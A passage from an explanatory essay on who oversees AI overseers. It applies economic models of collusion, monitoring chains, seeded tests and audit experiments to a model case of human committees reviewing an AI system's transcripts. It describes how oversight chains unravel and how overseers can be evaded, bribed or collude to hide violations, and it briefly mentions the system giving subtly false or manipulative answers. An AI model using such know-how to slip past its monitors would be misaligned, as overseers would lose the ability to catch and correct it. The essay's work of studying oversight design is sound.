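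The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a different incentive in 1972. To explain why firms exist, they used an example of two men lifting cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each man contributed, so either could slack at the other's expense. The team can appoint a monitor, but the monitor might slack too. Their solution was to let the monitor keep whatever remained after paying everyone else. A monitor who watched badly would then lose money, so on their account the monitor would not need another overseer.

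In the model case, this would mean giving the top overseer a large share in the developer. That would work if the developer's profits fell by the full cost of any harm that bad oversight allowed, but they probably wouldn't. Suppose a stricter review would reduce the chance of a £10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The review is worth £10 million to everyone combined. An owner whose whole stake is £100 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth at most £100,000 to the owner. If it cost £1 million, the owner would save money by skipping it.

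The owner would also profit from useful answers, so holding back a doubtful one could immediately lose the owner money. A loading foreman has much less of this problem, because careful watching makes the team more productive. Liability for harm to outsiders would bring the owner's interests closer to the public's, but only up to the amount the owner could pay. Economists have also looked for incentives that don't depend on ownership, including a contract in Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) that makes the monitor responsible for the monitoring technology.

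### Guards who watch one another

Guardians can oversee one another in a circle instead of an upward chain. Hurwicz imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Every guardian therefore has a guardian, and no fourth person is needed.

Hurwicz attached a large condition to this, which is that watching someone must make them honest. If it does, guard 1 watches properly because guard 2 is watching him, guard 2 because guard 3 is watching him, and guard 3 because guard 1 is watching him. But if guards watch properly only when they are watched, they can also all neglect their duty. Guard 1 ignores guard 3, who ignores guard 2, who ignores guard 1, so none of them has anything to fear. The circular arrangement alone doesn't determine which will happen.

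One guard who monitors on principle could give the others in a circle a reason to monitor too. If guard 1 watches guard 3 properly, guard 3 has a reason to watch guard 2, who then has a reason to watch guard 1. This works only if guard 1 can detect and punish neglect and the guards don't collude. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that the circle invites collusion because each guard indirectly controls their own monitor.

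The developer could make the oversight circular by letting the first committee inspect how the board handles the second committee's reports. The first committee would need access to the board's records and the right to complain to someone who could act. At present the board can dismiss the committee's members, so they would be inspecting the people with the most power over them. The developer would at least have to remove the board's power to dismiss anyone inspecting it.

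James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed American constitution, applies mutual checking to government. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but internal evidence suggests Madison wrote it.) Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have a personal motive to do so, so that the branches would keep one another in their places.

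Madison thought that keeping the branches of government independent required members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and to depend on the other branches as little as possible for pay. He allowed an exception for appointing judges, because they needed special qualifications and because permanent tenure would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

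The model case falls well short of this, because one board appoints both committees. The developer could let an outside body appoint the second committee, or give that committee's members long fixed terms and guaranteed pay. The developer would also have to give the committees different interests. If everyone's bonus depended on releasing useful answers, the committees would have little reason to resist each other, however carefully the rules divided their powers. One committee could instead report to the developer's insurer, which would lose money if something went wrong, while the other reported to the research staff who wanted the answers.

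Madison also worried that an executive with an absolute veto over legislation might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The second committee's power to halt all sessions could have the same weakness. Its members might hesitate to stop a whole programme over one odd summary, so a power to delay a single answer could be more useful.

Madison didn't think rivalry between branches was enough by itself. He considered dependence on the people the primary control on government and called the other safeguards "auxiliary precautions". He also distrusted protecting minorities through a power independent of society, because that power might side with the majority or turn against everyone. An outside body that appointed the second committee but answered to nobody would raise the same worry.

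### Whether anyone can know

The slogan merges the question of whether the last overseer will behave well with the question of whether anyone else has good reason to believe it. An honest last overseer ends the regress even if nobody can prove their honesty, because the sessions are then well supervised, though the developer may simply have been lucky in its choice. But the developer can't tell from the outside whether it has appointed an honest overseer or a good liar. The FBI, for example, trusted Robert Hanssen enough to put him on its inspection staff while he was spying for Moscow.

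Hurwicz's idea of intervenors explains how a chain of guardians could end, but not how to identify an intervenor. A clean record is some evidence of honesty. Suppose 5% of candidates for the last post are dishonest, and a dishonest one does something detectable in 1% of sessions. After 100 clean sessions, the chance that a candidate is dishonest falls from 5% to about 1.9%. But a dishonest candidate waiting for one valuable opportunity would behave perfectly until it came. If all dishonest candidates did this, the chance would still be 5% after 100 clean sessions.

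Arrangements based on devices or incentives are easier to check than an overseer's character. An engineer can test a lock, and a lawyer can read an employment contract. The developer could then rely on its knowledge of the overseer's situation instead of trusting their conscience. But it would have to know the whole situation, including debts, loyalties and offers from rivals. The FBI, for example, employed Hanssen without knowing that Moscow was also paying him.

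Examining the last overseer can start another regress, because if an examiner declares them trustworthy, the developer needs a reason to trust the examiner. This is more manageable than adding guardians forever, since the examiner can show the evidence to several independent people, who can check it without supervising every session. Secrecy makes this harder, because a developer that fears how the system's words might affect readers has a reason to withhold the transcripts from the people who could check them.

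## Collusion along a chain of overseers

Collusion, an agreement between an overseer and the person overseen to hide misconduct, can let people lower down a chain deceive even an honest last overseer. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished a deal to misreport what supervision has found from a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. In the model case, the first committee might leave a forbidden question out of its summary or agree to skim the interlocutor's transcripts. Skimming is harder to prove because a member who never noticed the question can honestly say so.

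### Why a supervisor might sell silence

Much of the economics of collusion builds on a three-level model in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). An agent does work for a principal, such as the owner of a firm, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The owner can't base anyone's pay on the true quality of the parts, only on their delivery and the engineer's report.

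An owner who can see every payment between the people involved can get an honest report cheaply. The owner pays the engineer the same wage whatever the engineer reports, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner pays the worker less when there are many faults.

This changes if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If a bad report would cost the worker £1,000, the worker will pay up to £1,000 to prevent it, and an engineer on a fixed wage has no financial reason to refuse. The owner can outbid the worker by offering the engineer at least £1,000 for a bad report. Harsher penalties for the worker therefore increase the amount the owner must offer to keep the engineer honest.

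Outbidding the worker may still not be enough. In Tirole's example, the engineer and the worker make their deal before the work begins and share whatever the owner pays them. If a bad report reduces their combined pay, they hide the faults. If it doesn't, they have no reason to hide them, but the worker also has no reason to avoid making them. The engineer is useless either way, so the owner wouldn't hire one. A bounty for every violation that the first committee catches could fail in the same way, because the committee and the interlocutor could stage violations and share the money.

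The supervisor regains some value if the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to an observable result that depends on the quality of the work, such as the number of customers who complain. A developer has fewer such results, since the harm from a misleading answer may appear years later or never be traceable to the session.

### Why the rewards have to keep growing

Strulovici considered a chain in which every overseer faces the supervisor's temptation. Somebody may commit an offence, and overseer 1 may investigate and may accuse that person. Overseer 2 may then investigate whether overseer 1 had any evidence, overseer 3 may investigate overseer 2's accusation, and so on. Each investigation costs the overseer c and finds any misconduct with probability λ < 1. The process ends when an overseer reports nothing.

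Overseer n receives a reward, Rₙ, for accusing the previous overseer, and pays a fine, Pₙ, if accused by the next one. An overseer who finds misconduct can instead hide it in exchange for a payment from the culprit.

Whether they make this deal depends on what the two of them would gain or lose together. If overseer n exposes the culprit, overseer n gains Rₙ but risks a false accusation from the next overseer. If the chance of that is a, the expected fine is aPₙ. The culprit loses Pₙ₋₁. If overseer n stays silent, none of this happens. Silence therefore leaves the pair better off unless

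Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + aPₙ

So the reward for exposure must be at least the fine that the culprit would avoid plus the exposer's expected fine for a false accusation. For example, if the culprit faces a fine of 4, and the exposer has a 10% chance of being fined 5 for a false accusation, the reward must be at least 4.5. If the reward is only 3, exposure is worth 2.5 to the exposer, so both gain from any bribe between 2.5 and the 4 that the culprit would be fined.

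A generous reward prevents this deal but tempts overseers to invent accusations. Each overseer has four options.

| What the overseer does | Cost of investigating | When the overseer collects the reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates and reports truthfully | c | Only after finding misconduct | A false accusation |
| Accuses without investigating | None | Always | A fine, whether the next overseer investigates or accuses regardless |
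| Investigates, then accuses whatever the result | c | Always | The same fine, though an overseer who found real misconduct fears only a false accusation |
| Reports nothing without investigating | None | Never | None |

To discourage false accusations, the expected fine for making one must be at least as large as the reward. The next overseer investigates truthfully with probability q, and then catches a false accuser with probability λ. With probability s, the next overseer makes an accusation regardless of the facts. A false accuser therefore pays the fine with probability λq + s. This is less than 1 if the next overseer ever investigates truthfully, so the fine must be larger than the reward.

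These two requirements make each reward larger than the one before, so the rewards rise without limit. Overseer n's fine has to exceed overseer n's reward, or overseer n will invent accusations. Overseer n + 1's reward has to be at least as large as overseer n's fine, or the two will collude.

Strulovici's proof also gives a minimum rate of growth. Let M be the largest reward the organisation can pay. Accusing someone without investigating saves c, so an overseer will do this unless the next one investigates often enough to make it risky. This requires q to be at least c/M. The rewards grow most slowly when the next overseer investigates only that often and accuses regardless the rest of the time. Even then, each reward must be at least G times the one before, where

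G = 1 / (1 − (1 − λ)c/M)

If λ = 0.8, c = 1 and M = 10, then G is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A reward that starts at 1, the cost of one investigation, passes the ceiling of 10 after about 114 tiers. If overseers investigated truthfully half the time instead of a tenth, the rewards would have to grow by at least 11% per tier and pass the ceiling after 22 tiers.

The ceiling on rewards affects the whole chain, even though it is 114 tiers away. Once the required reward exceeds what the organisation can pay, some overseer has no reason to investigate truthfully. The overseer before that one then has no honest successor to fear, so has no reason to investigate truthfully either, and the same applies to each earlier overseer back to the first. This is Strulovici's theorem: if rewards are bounded, no overseer investigates truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium, meaning a stable pattern of behaviour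 in which the rewards are high enough to prevent side deals. Strulovici concluded that, on these assumptions, "no one" will guard the guardians.

### A chain with a last overseer

Nobody will build 114 tiers, so a short chain with a definite end is more relevant to a developer. Such a chain can be analysed by backward induction, starting from the last overseer. Nobody checks this person, so they will make an accusation whatever the facts are if they gain by it, and won't bother to investigate if they don't. Either way, what they announce carries no information about the overseer below, who therefore gains nothing by being honest and won't investigate either. The same reasoning applies to each overseer down to the first.

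In the model case, an idle board leaves the committees below it with no reason to work, as the regress of guardians showed. A busy board can be just as useless if its members look good to the owners when they criticise the second committee. They will then criticise it however well it works, so the committee can't protect itself from criticism by reading transcripts.

Self-interest and an unchecked last overseer are enough for this argument, so it doesn't depend on collusion. Collusion matters most when a chain has no last overseer, or when the last overseer is honest but the people below might still make a deal.

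*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents* (Strulovici, 2020) illustrates the same unravelling with a doping test in which nobody is bribed. One laboratory tests an athlete's blood sample. If the result is positive, a second laboratory tests the only remaining sample. No later test can contradict the second laboratory, so it can report whatever suits it. The first laboratory knows that its result will be compared with a report unconnected to the truth, so it has no reason to run its own test properly. A thousand samples wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone would know that they must eventually run out.

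Strulovici reached a more hopeful result for evidence that people can recheck without using it up, such as a mathematical proof. Later investigators can examine the same question, so the right incentives can lead even people with no interest in the truth to report it. The organisation rewards people if later findings confirm their reports and punishes them if later findings contradict those reports.

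Any number of overseers can check the same AI transcript, because reading it doesn't change it or use it up. But if someone altered the transcript before anyone read it, every reader would be misled in the same way. A transcript also doesn't record what a committee member privately promised the interlocutor, or whether the member read it.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Strulovici assumed that overseers have no ethical motives. Relaxing this harsh assumption slightly can make a large difference. If the board in the model case is honest and investigates every accusation by the second committee with λ = 0.8, a false accuser pays the fine 80% of the time. A fine of 1.25 times the reward is then enough to discourage false accusations, and the rewards stay far below the ceiling even if both committees are entirely selfish.

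The overseers don't need to be sure that someone above them is honest. In the 2020 paper, Strulovici pointed out that a small chance p of an honest later investigator can be enough, provided that the rewards and punishments are of the order of 1/p. With a 5% chance, they would have to be roughly 20 times as large as with certainty, which may be more than any employer can impose. But if an overseer is honest and nobody expects it, colleagues have no reason to behave better and will dismiss that overseer's reports.

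The basic model also lets an overseer who reports nothing escape all scrutiny. In the model case, the second committee can read a transcript that the first has passed as harmless, so the first committee risks being caught if it stays silent. Strulovici sketched an extension in which the next overseer checks silence as well as accusations. The rewards or fines still have to grow without limit if overseers catch neglect and false accusations less than half the time. With λ = 0.8 for both, his proof no longer rules out honest oversight in an endless chain, but that doesn't mean the overseers would be honest. In a finite chain, honest oversight would still fail, starting with the last overseer.

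Much of the problem depends on whether evidence can be forged. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a three-level organisation and found that collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs if the supervisor can conceal evidence but can't invent it. High rewards for exposure are then much safer, since nobody can collect them with a made-up charge. A log that no one can alter would give the committees unforgeable evidence of what the system wrote, but whether a plausible answer was harmful is a matter of judgement, and a member could assert or deny harm for money.

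Strulovici also assumed that overseers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, but most people would dislike gambling with their job. An exposer who fears a false accusation needs a larger reward, but the same fear makes people less willing to invent accusations, so it isn't clear which way this changes the result. Culprits also can't always pay what silence is worth to them. Somebody facing prison might value silence at millions but have only a few thousand pounds, which the developer could cheaply outbid.

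Side deals do happen. Strulovici cited the police corruption in New York City that the Knapp and Mollen commissions investigated. But the deals are hard to enforce, because no court will help a culprit whose overseer takes the money and then reports them or demands more. The culprit may also offer too little because they don't know how large the overseer's reward is.

A long working relationship makes such promises easier to keep. Tirole thought this might explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer could rotate its committee members for the same reason, although it would lose people who had learned to recognise the system's odd replies.

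A corrupt overseer may still discourage misconduct. An overseer who can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand will ask for a bribe equal to the full fine, so the culprit pays as much as if the overseer had reported the offence. Such bribery might be tolerable for minor traffic offences, but it would be much worse for an AI developer, which needs to know about the violation because its engineers may already be using a harmful answer from the AI.

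### Circles and extra pairs of eyes

In Hurwicz's circle, guards could trade favours for silence, since each has the indirect control over their own monitor that Strulovici objected to. If guard 2 catches guard 1 neglecting the treasure, guard 1 can reward guard 2 for keeping quiet. Guard 1 watches guard 3, who watches guard 2, so guard 1 can go easy on guard 3 if guard 3 goes easy on guard 2.

Strulovici noted that people rarely monitor their own monitors. This objection applies to letting the first committee inspect the board. Inspection would give the committee some protection, but it would also let the two sides bargain, and the easiest bargain would be to exchange favourable reports.

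Adding overseers to the same tier is more promising. Strulovici remarked in a footnote that two or more at each level might make collusion harder, although they would have to agree on a joint finding. Lleonart-Anguix (2026), in *Essays on Organizational Design, Digital Platforms, and Media Economics*, worked out when a firm should assign two independent supervisors to the same worker. The worker has to bribe both to hide anything, so the firm can pay each supervisor less to stay honest. For example, a worker with £1,000 to lose can't offer both supervisors more than £500 each, so a reward of just over £500 for whichever of them reports the worker would be enough, compared with £1,000 for a lone supervisor.

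In Lleonart-Anguix's model, the saving can exceed the cost of the extra supervisor when detection works well and the pressure to collude is strong. The saving is smaller if supervisors have good job offers elsewhere, because the firm must then pay them well to keep them. In a student term paper, which deserves less weight, Xiong also found that a second parallel supervisor was always worth the cost, but a level above the supervisor's own supervisor never was.

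The supervisors might still collude with each other as well as with the worker. In the 2020 paper, Strulovici raised this problem for laboratories that test blood samples simultaneously and earn a reward when their results match. The laboratories could agree on a result beforehand. The authority that compares the results might also favour one answer and help the laboratories coordinate on it, so somebody would have to monitor the authority.

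In the model case, the rule for reporting a problem matters as much as the number of people on the committee. If the first committee can report the interlocutor only when all five members agree, the interlocutor can block a report by colluding with one member, but would need to collude with all five if any member could go to the second committee alone. This is another reason to let any one member raise an alarm, even if releasing an answer requires all five to agree.

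### Collusion without a bribe

Cash bribes are unlikely in the model case, and Tirole expected most hidden payments to take other forms. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, where managers found it very hard to learn what was happening in their workshops from the foremen, who mostly sided with the workers. Crozier thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led supervisors to falsify information so that the people under them could achieve adequate results.

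The interlocutor and the first committee might drift into something similar. They would have worked together for months and all want the programme to continue. Suppose the interlocutor strays beyond the approved questions and gets a valuable answer. The committee notices, but it let two similar sessions pass the week before. Reporting this one would embarrass the members, might halt the sessions, and could get a colleague fired. They decide the lapse was minor and leave it out of the summary. Nobody has proposed a deal, but the second committee is left as uninformed as if somebody had. The next lapse will be harder to report, because the members would have to explain why they kept quiet about this one.

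Overcoming loyalty alone can take a smaller reward than overcoming bribery. In the earlier example, the exposer's reward had to be at least 4.5, of which 4 was needed to match what the culprit could pay. If bribery is impossible but losing a friend would hurt the exposer as much as a fine of 2, a reward of 2.5 is enough. But a developer can't ban friendship the way it can ban bribes and look for them in bank records. It may not want to, since a committee whose members distrust the interlocutor may hear less about the interlocutor's doubts.

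A committee can also collude with the people above it. *Supervision in Firms* describes a three-level firm in which the supervisor may agree with either the agent or the principal to write an uninformative report. In the model case, a board that wants to show regulators or investors a clean record might prefer not to hear about violations, and the second committee could realise this without being told.

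Overseers may stop reporting problems even if they feel no loyalty to the people they watch. Marinovic and Szydlowski modelled a monitor who becomes discouraged when manipulation goes undetected for a long time, which lets the person being monitored continue at low risk. In the first committee, such discouragement would add to the complacency that a long run of uneventful sessions already encourages, and the interlocutor would probably notice.

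There is some field evidence that an extra tier of oversight can reduce ordinary favouritism. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026), in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, ran an experiment in a public service that trains farmers, where some supervisors had a say in their staff's bonuses. Light oversight of the supervisors reduced favouritism in the bonuses and made evaluations depend more on merit. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Strulovici's theorem, since the overseers evidently helped somewhat. But giving a friend an undeserved bonus is much less serious than hiding a violation, and a supervisor can stop doing it without ending anybody's career.

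## Ways to verify overseers without adding another tier

Strulovici's chains of selfish overseers fail because the only check on an overseer's report is the word of the next overseer. A developer can avoid this if it already knows the right answers to some of the questions it puts to its committees. It can then check their reports against those answers without appointing anyone to review them.

### The owner who takes money from her own till

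Rahman introduced the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to check the till herself, so she hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays him a fixed wage, he loses nothing by skipping the count. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can do that without counting too.

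In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

A developer can do the same by secretly planting violations, called seeded tests, in some of the transcripts that a committee reads. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain a seeded test, and reading a transcript carefully takes a committee member effort worth 1. Under Rahman's formula, the developer pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a correct report of "clean", 1/0.1, or 10, for a correct report of "violation", and nothing for a wrong report.

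| What the member does | Average pay per transcript | Effort | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it and reports truthfully | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports "clean" without reading | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reports "violation" without reading | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Honest work and guessing leave the member equally well off, so the member has no reason to prefer either. Raising both payments by 20% makes reading the better choice, leaving the member with 1.4 compared with 1.2 for guessing. These figures assume that a careful reader always finds the planted violation. If careful readers find only 80% of planted violations, the developer has to raise the payments by more than 25%.

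Under this scheme, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the theft. He will still report it, because he can't tell it from one of Ann's tests. Suppose 1% of the transcripts without a test contain a real violation. Any violation a member finds then has about a 92% chance of being a test, so reporting it earns about 9.2 on average, compared with 0.09 for calling the transcript clean. The tests have to look like real violations, because a member who could recognise them would report only the tests.

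Employers already use similar schemes. Rahman mentioned baggage inspectors whose screens sometimes show superimposed images of bombs, and an online marketplace for small tasks that occasionally gives workers images of known quality.

Rahman also used the contract to answer the regress of guardians. Suppose a committee member finds a shortcut. If it leads to the same reports as careful reading, whatever the interlocutor does, the developer loses nothing. If it leads to different reports in some situation, the developer can create that situation and make the member's pay depend on the result. Nobody has to watch the member in either case. The argument assumes that people have a limited set of choices and that the developer can make the payments as large as necessary.

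Rahman rejected Alchian and Demsetz's proposal to make the monitor the owner, because an owner who pays the workers can save money by claiming they didn't work. He preferred to have the monitor report on the work and someone else set the tests.

### Rare tests and leaked schedules

The payment for catching a violation grows as tests become rarer. It is 100 times the cost of reading a transcript when 1% of transcripts contain tests, and 1,000 times when 0.1% do. The average pay per transcript stays at twice the reading cost, but the member would earn about half of it in rare, large payments. If the developer can pay at most 50 times the reading cost for one report and can't impose fines, it has to put tests in at least 2% of transcripts.

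Frequent tests take up the committee's time. In Rahman's main example, the worker has to shirk occasionally so that the monitor has something to find, and the firm loses that work. Rahman suggested instead using a signal that doesn't interrupt the work, such as having the worker change the colour of his socks. For a transcript, the equivalent might be a wrong date in the heading. Noticing it would show that a member had read the page, but not that they could recognise a harmful answer.

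The scheme fails if the test schedule leaks, because a member who knows which transcripts contain tests can collect the full payment without reading any of them. Over 500 transcripts, this saves the member effort worth 500, so the member would gain by buying the schedule for any less than that. Rahman acknowledged that his contracts don't prevent collusion. He found a version in which the worker has no reason to tell the monitor the truth for free, but the monitor could still buy the information.

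The interlocutor therefore shouldn't know about the tests. The developer could plant violations in copies of the transcripts after the sessions. That would work for the second committee, which reads them later, but the first committee watches live and would notice the change. To test the first committee, the developer would need to stage whole sessions, with someone else playing the interlocutor. It would also have to ensure that nobody acted on a planted answer the committee wrongly released.

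### What a clean record proves

If a committee misses each planted violation independently with probability p, it will catch n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A committee that has caught all n therefore has a miss rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For 30 tests, this limit is about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation.

| Tests passed without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible | Time needed at two tests a week |
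|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 15 weeks |
| 100 | about 3% | about a year |
| 300 | about 1% | about 3 years |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | nearly 10 years |

Thirty tests are enough to expose a committee that isn't reading, but they can barely distinguish a good committee from a mediocre one. A committee that misses 5% of violations would still pass all 30 about 21% of the time. One miss in 30 raises the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate to about 15%. A thousand tests give a much tighter limit, but they take so long that members may leave or grow careless before the testing ends, which would make the early results out of date.

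The limit also applies only to violations like the planted ones. If every test involves an interlocutor asking a forbidden question, a perfect score doesn't measure how often the committee misses a subtly false answer from the system. The developer can vary the tests, but it can't plant a kind of violation that nobody has thought of.

A run of passed tests, like a clean record in ordinary sessions, is weak evidence that a committee member won't betray their role on one chosen occasion. A member who has agreed with the interlocutor to hide a single violation can still report every test honestly, because the interlocutor can tell them which violation is real.

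### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on making overseers report honestly comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, many polluting plants there needed a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. Regulators, auditors and plants still agreed that the audits were unreliable. A plant could often buy an audit for less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

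*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants and left the others under the old system. They assigned each chosen plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor withhold payment. The fee was 45,000 rupees, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.

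Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these back-checks might happen. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

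Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new arrangement. This suggests that the improvement came from changes in how firms behaved, not only from better firms joining. Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Part of that figure comes from a few extreme readings under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

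The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing of the pay. Some false reporting also continued. In the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

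A developer could copy much of this by drawing reviewers at random from a pool for each session, paying them from a fund that the research staff don't control, and having outsiders reread one transcript in five soon afterwards. Pollution is easier to back-check than advice, though, because both visitors can use the same instrument. If two people disagree about whether a reply was manipulative, that doesn't show who was right. Duflo and colleagues also had to treat the colleges' readings as the truth, which was reasonable because the colleges never audited these plants for a living. A developer may struggle to find outsiders who are both qualified and uninvolved.

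### Undercover tests at American airports

In June 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that Department of Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at dozens of the busiest US airports. Screeners from the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed 67 of 70 tests, according to Fox 13's *TSA screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests to catch bombs, firearms* (2015). One investigator set off a metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back (Fortune, 2015).

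Professional testers may be better at hiding things than most smugglers, so the miss rate for ordinary passengers with something to hide may be lower than 96%. The total also doesn't show whether the screener wasn't looking, looked but didn't recognise the object, or had a machine that failed to show it. The department said such numbers "never look good out of context", as International Business Times reported, but a failure rate this high was hard to explain away.

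The department reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered immediate changes. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) finished its report on the tests that September, but the results were secret. The TSA also found that one of its own covert testing programmes was unreliable. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers in 2016 that an independent contractor had repeated the testing and that the TSA's figures had probably overstated its screeners' performance. The TSA was still looking for the cause. A developer that tests its own committees could also get inflated results, so it would be safer for outsiders to design and run at least some of the tests.

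Finding a weakness also didn't guarantee that anyone fixed it. In 2017 the Inspector General's covert tests again found deficiencies among screeners, according to a 2019 GAO review. Since 2015, the TSA's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a formal correction process. By September 2018 none had been resolved, Defense Daily reported. A committee that fails its seeded tests is no safer unless somebody retrains or replaces its members, or gives them less to read.

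### Giving an informant cover

A colleague may know about a private deal that no seeded test would reveal, but informants risk retaliation. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told senators in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* that people in the federal government see whistleblowing as hazardous. If investigations start only after a complaint, the culprit can infer from an investigation that somebody has talked, and a committee of five has only a few suspects.

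*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an informant who sees whether an official is corrupt and sends a message to an authority, which then decides whether to investigate. The official can't read the message but can see an investigation begin, and threatens to punish the informant if one does. If the authority investigates every accusation and never investigates without one, the threat keeps the informant silent and the official never has to carry it out.

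The authority can weaken an official's threat against an informant by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. Suppose the official threatens a punishment of severity 10 if there is an investigation. If the authority investigates after every accusation and at no other time, speaking up raises the informant's expected punishment by 10. If it investigates 60% of the time after an accusation and 20% of the time without one, speaking up raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, and the expected punishment by 4. To restore the original deterrent, the official would have to threaten a punishment of severity 25. The official would also have to punish a silent informant 20% of the time, which makes the threat harder to maintain.

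Chassang and Padró i Miquel measured how much an investigation reveals by the ratio between the two rates, which is 3 in this example. They recommended lowering the ratio until people start to complain, then raising both rates together. If corruption stays the same, the number of complaints depends only on the ratio. So if complaints fall at a constant ratio, the authority can infer that corruption has fallen, not just that informants are afraid.

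Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), an earlier version of the work, gives a possible example. Until 2004, the British regulator of company accounts investigated only after credible complaints. After it began checking many companies routinely as well, complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50. A company's auditor often knows most about its accounts, and the routine checks may have made it harder to blame the auditor for an investigation. The economists called the evidence only suggestive, because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

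The second committee in the model case could provide this cover by calling for transcripts at random. A member of the first committee could then tip it off about a session, and its request for that transcript would look routine. But a developer can't ignore 40% of warnings about an AI system's answers when a single answer could do great harm. To act on every warning and keep the ratio at 3, it would also have to hold back a third of all other answers for review, which would delay a lot of harmless work.

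Chassang and Padró i Miquel also allowed for malicious informants, who gain when the authority investigates an honest person. A developer should treat a tip as a reason to look at the evidence, not as proof of misconduct.

### Building distrust into the rules

Institutionalised distrust is a broader approach, proposed for human oversight of AI while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. It comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies can earn trust by building suspicion of officials into their institutions. The proposal condenses his principles to six and uses them to counter two weaknesses of overseers, lack of competence and bad incentives.

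The principle of justification requires an institution to show that its overseers can do their job, preferably through experiments, before it relies on them. Seeded tests could supply this evidence, but the evidence is harder to produce where people disagree about what a good result is. People can agree on how to count injuries, for example, but not always on what makes a decision fair.

Periodic mandates limit how long an auditor serves the same client, so that the hope of repeat business doesn't make the auditor lenient. A developer that set similar limits for committee members could stagger the changes so that only one member was new at any time, which would limit the loss of experience.

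Collective decisions make it harder for one corrupt person to control the result, which is one reason for having juries. A group can also judge better than its members if they bring different knowledge, although groups sometimes amplify errors. The AI Act calls for two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but the proposal recommends at least three if the purpose is to improve a judgement by pooling opinions, because two are almost always too few for that.

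Limited competence (limits on an institution's powers) is meant to stop overseers from expanding their authority. It works best if several bodies have enough technical skill to check one another. Otherwise the others tend to defer to the one that understands the technology.

Justiciability and accountability let people harmed by bad oversight complain, appeal or sue. In the model case, an engineer could appeal if the first committee withheld an answer. Members of the public would find this harder because they wouldn't know the session had happened.

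Finally, transparency requires an institution to disclose how its oversight works, how well the overseers perform in tests, and whether they use AI. A developer could publish its committees' miss rates without revealing the transcripts or the test schedule.

These principles were designed mainly for public bodies. They should improve overseers' incentives, but their effect on competence is less certain, and rotation could reduce competence. Except for justification, they do more to discourage misconduct than to detect it.

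### What each measure verifies

The measures below are in order of how directly they test what an overseer does, from seeded tests to rules that mostly reduce temptation.

| Measure | Attention | Competence | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
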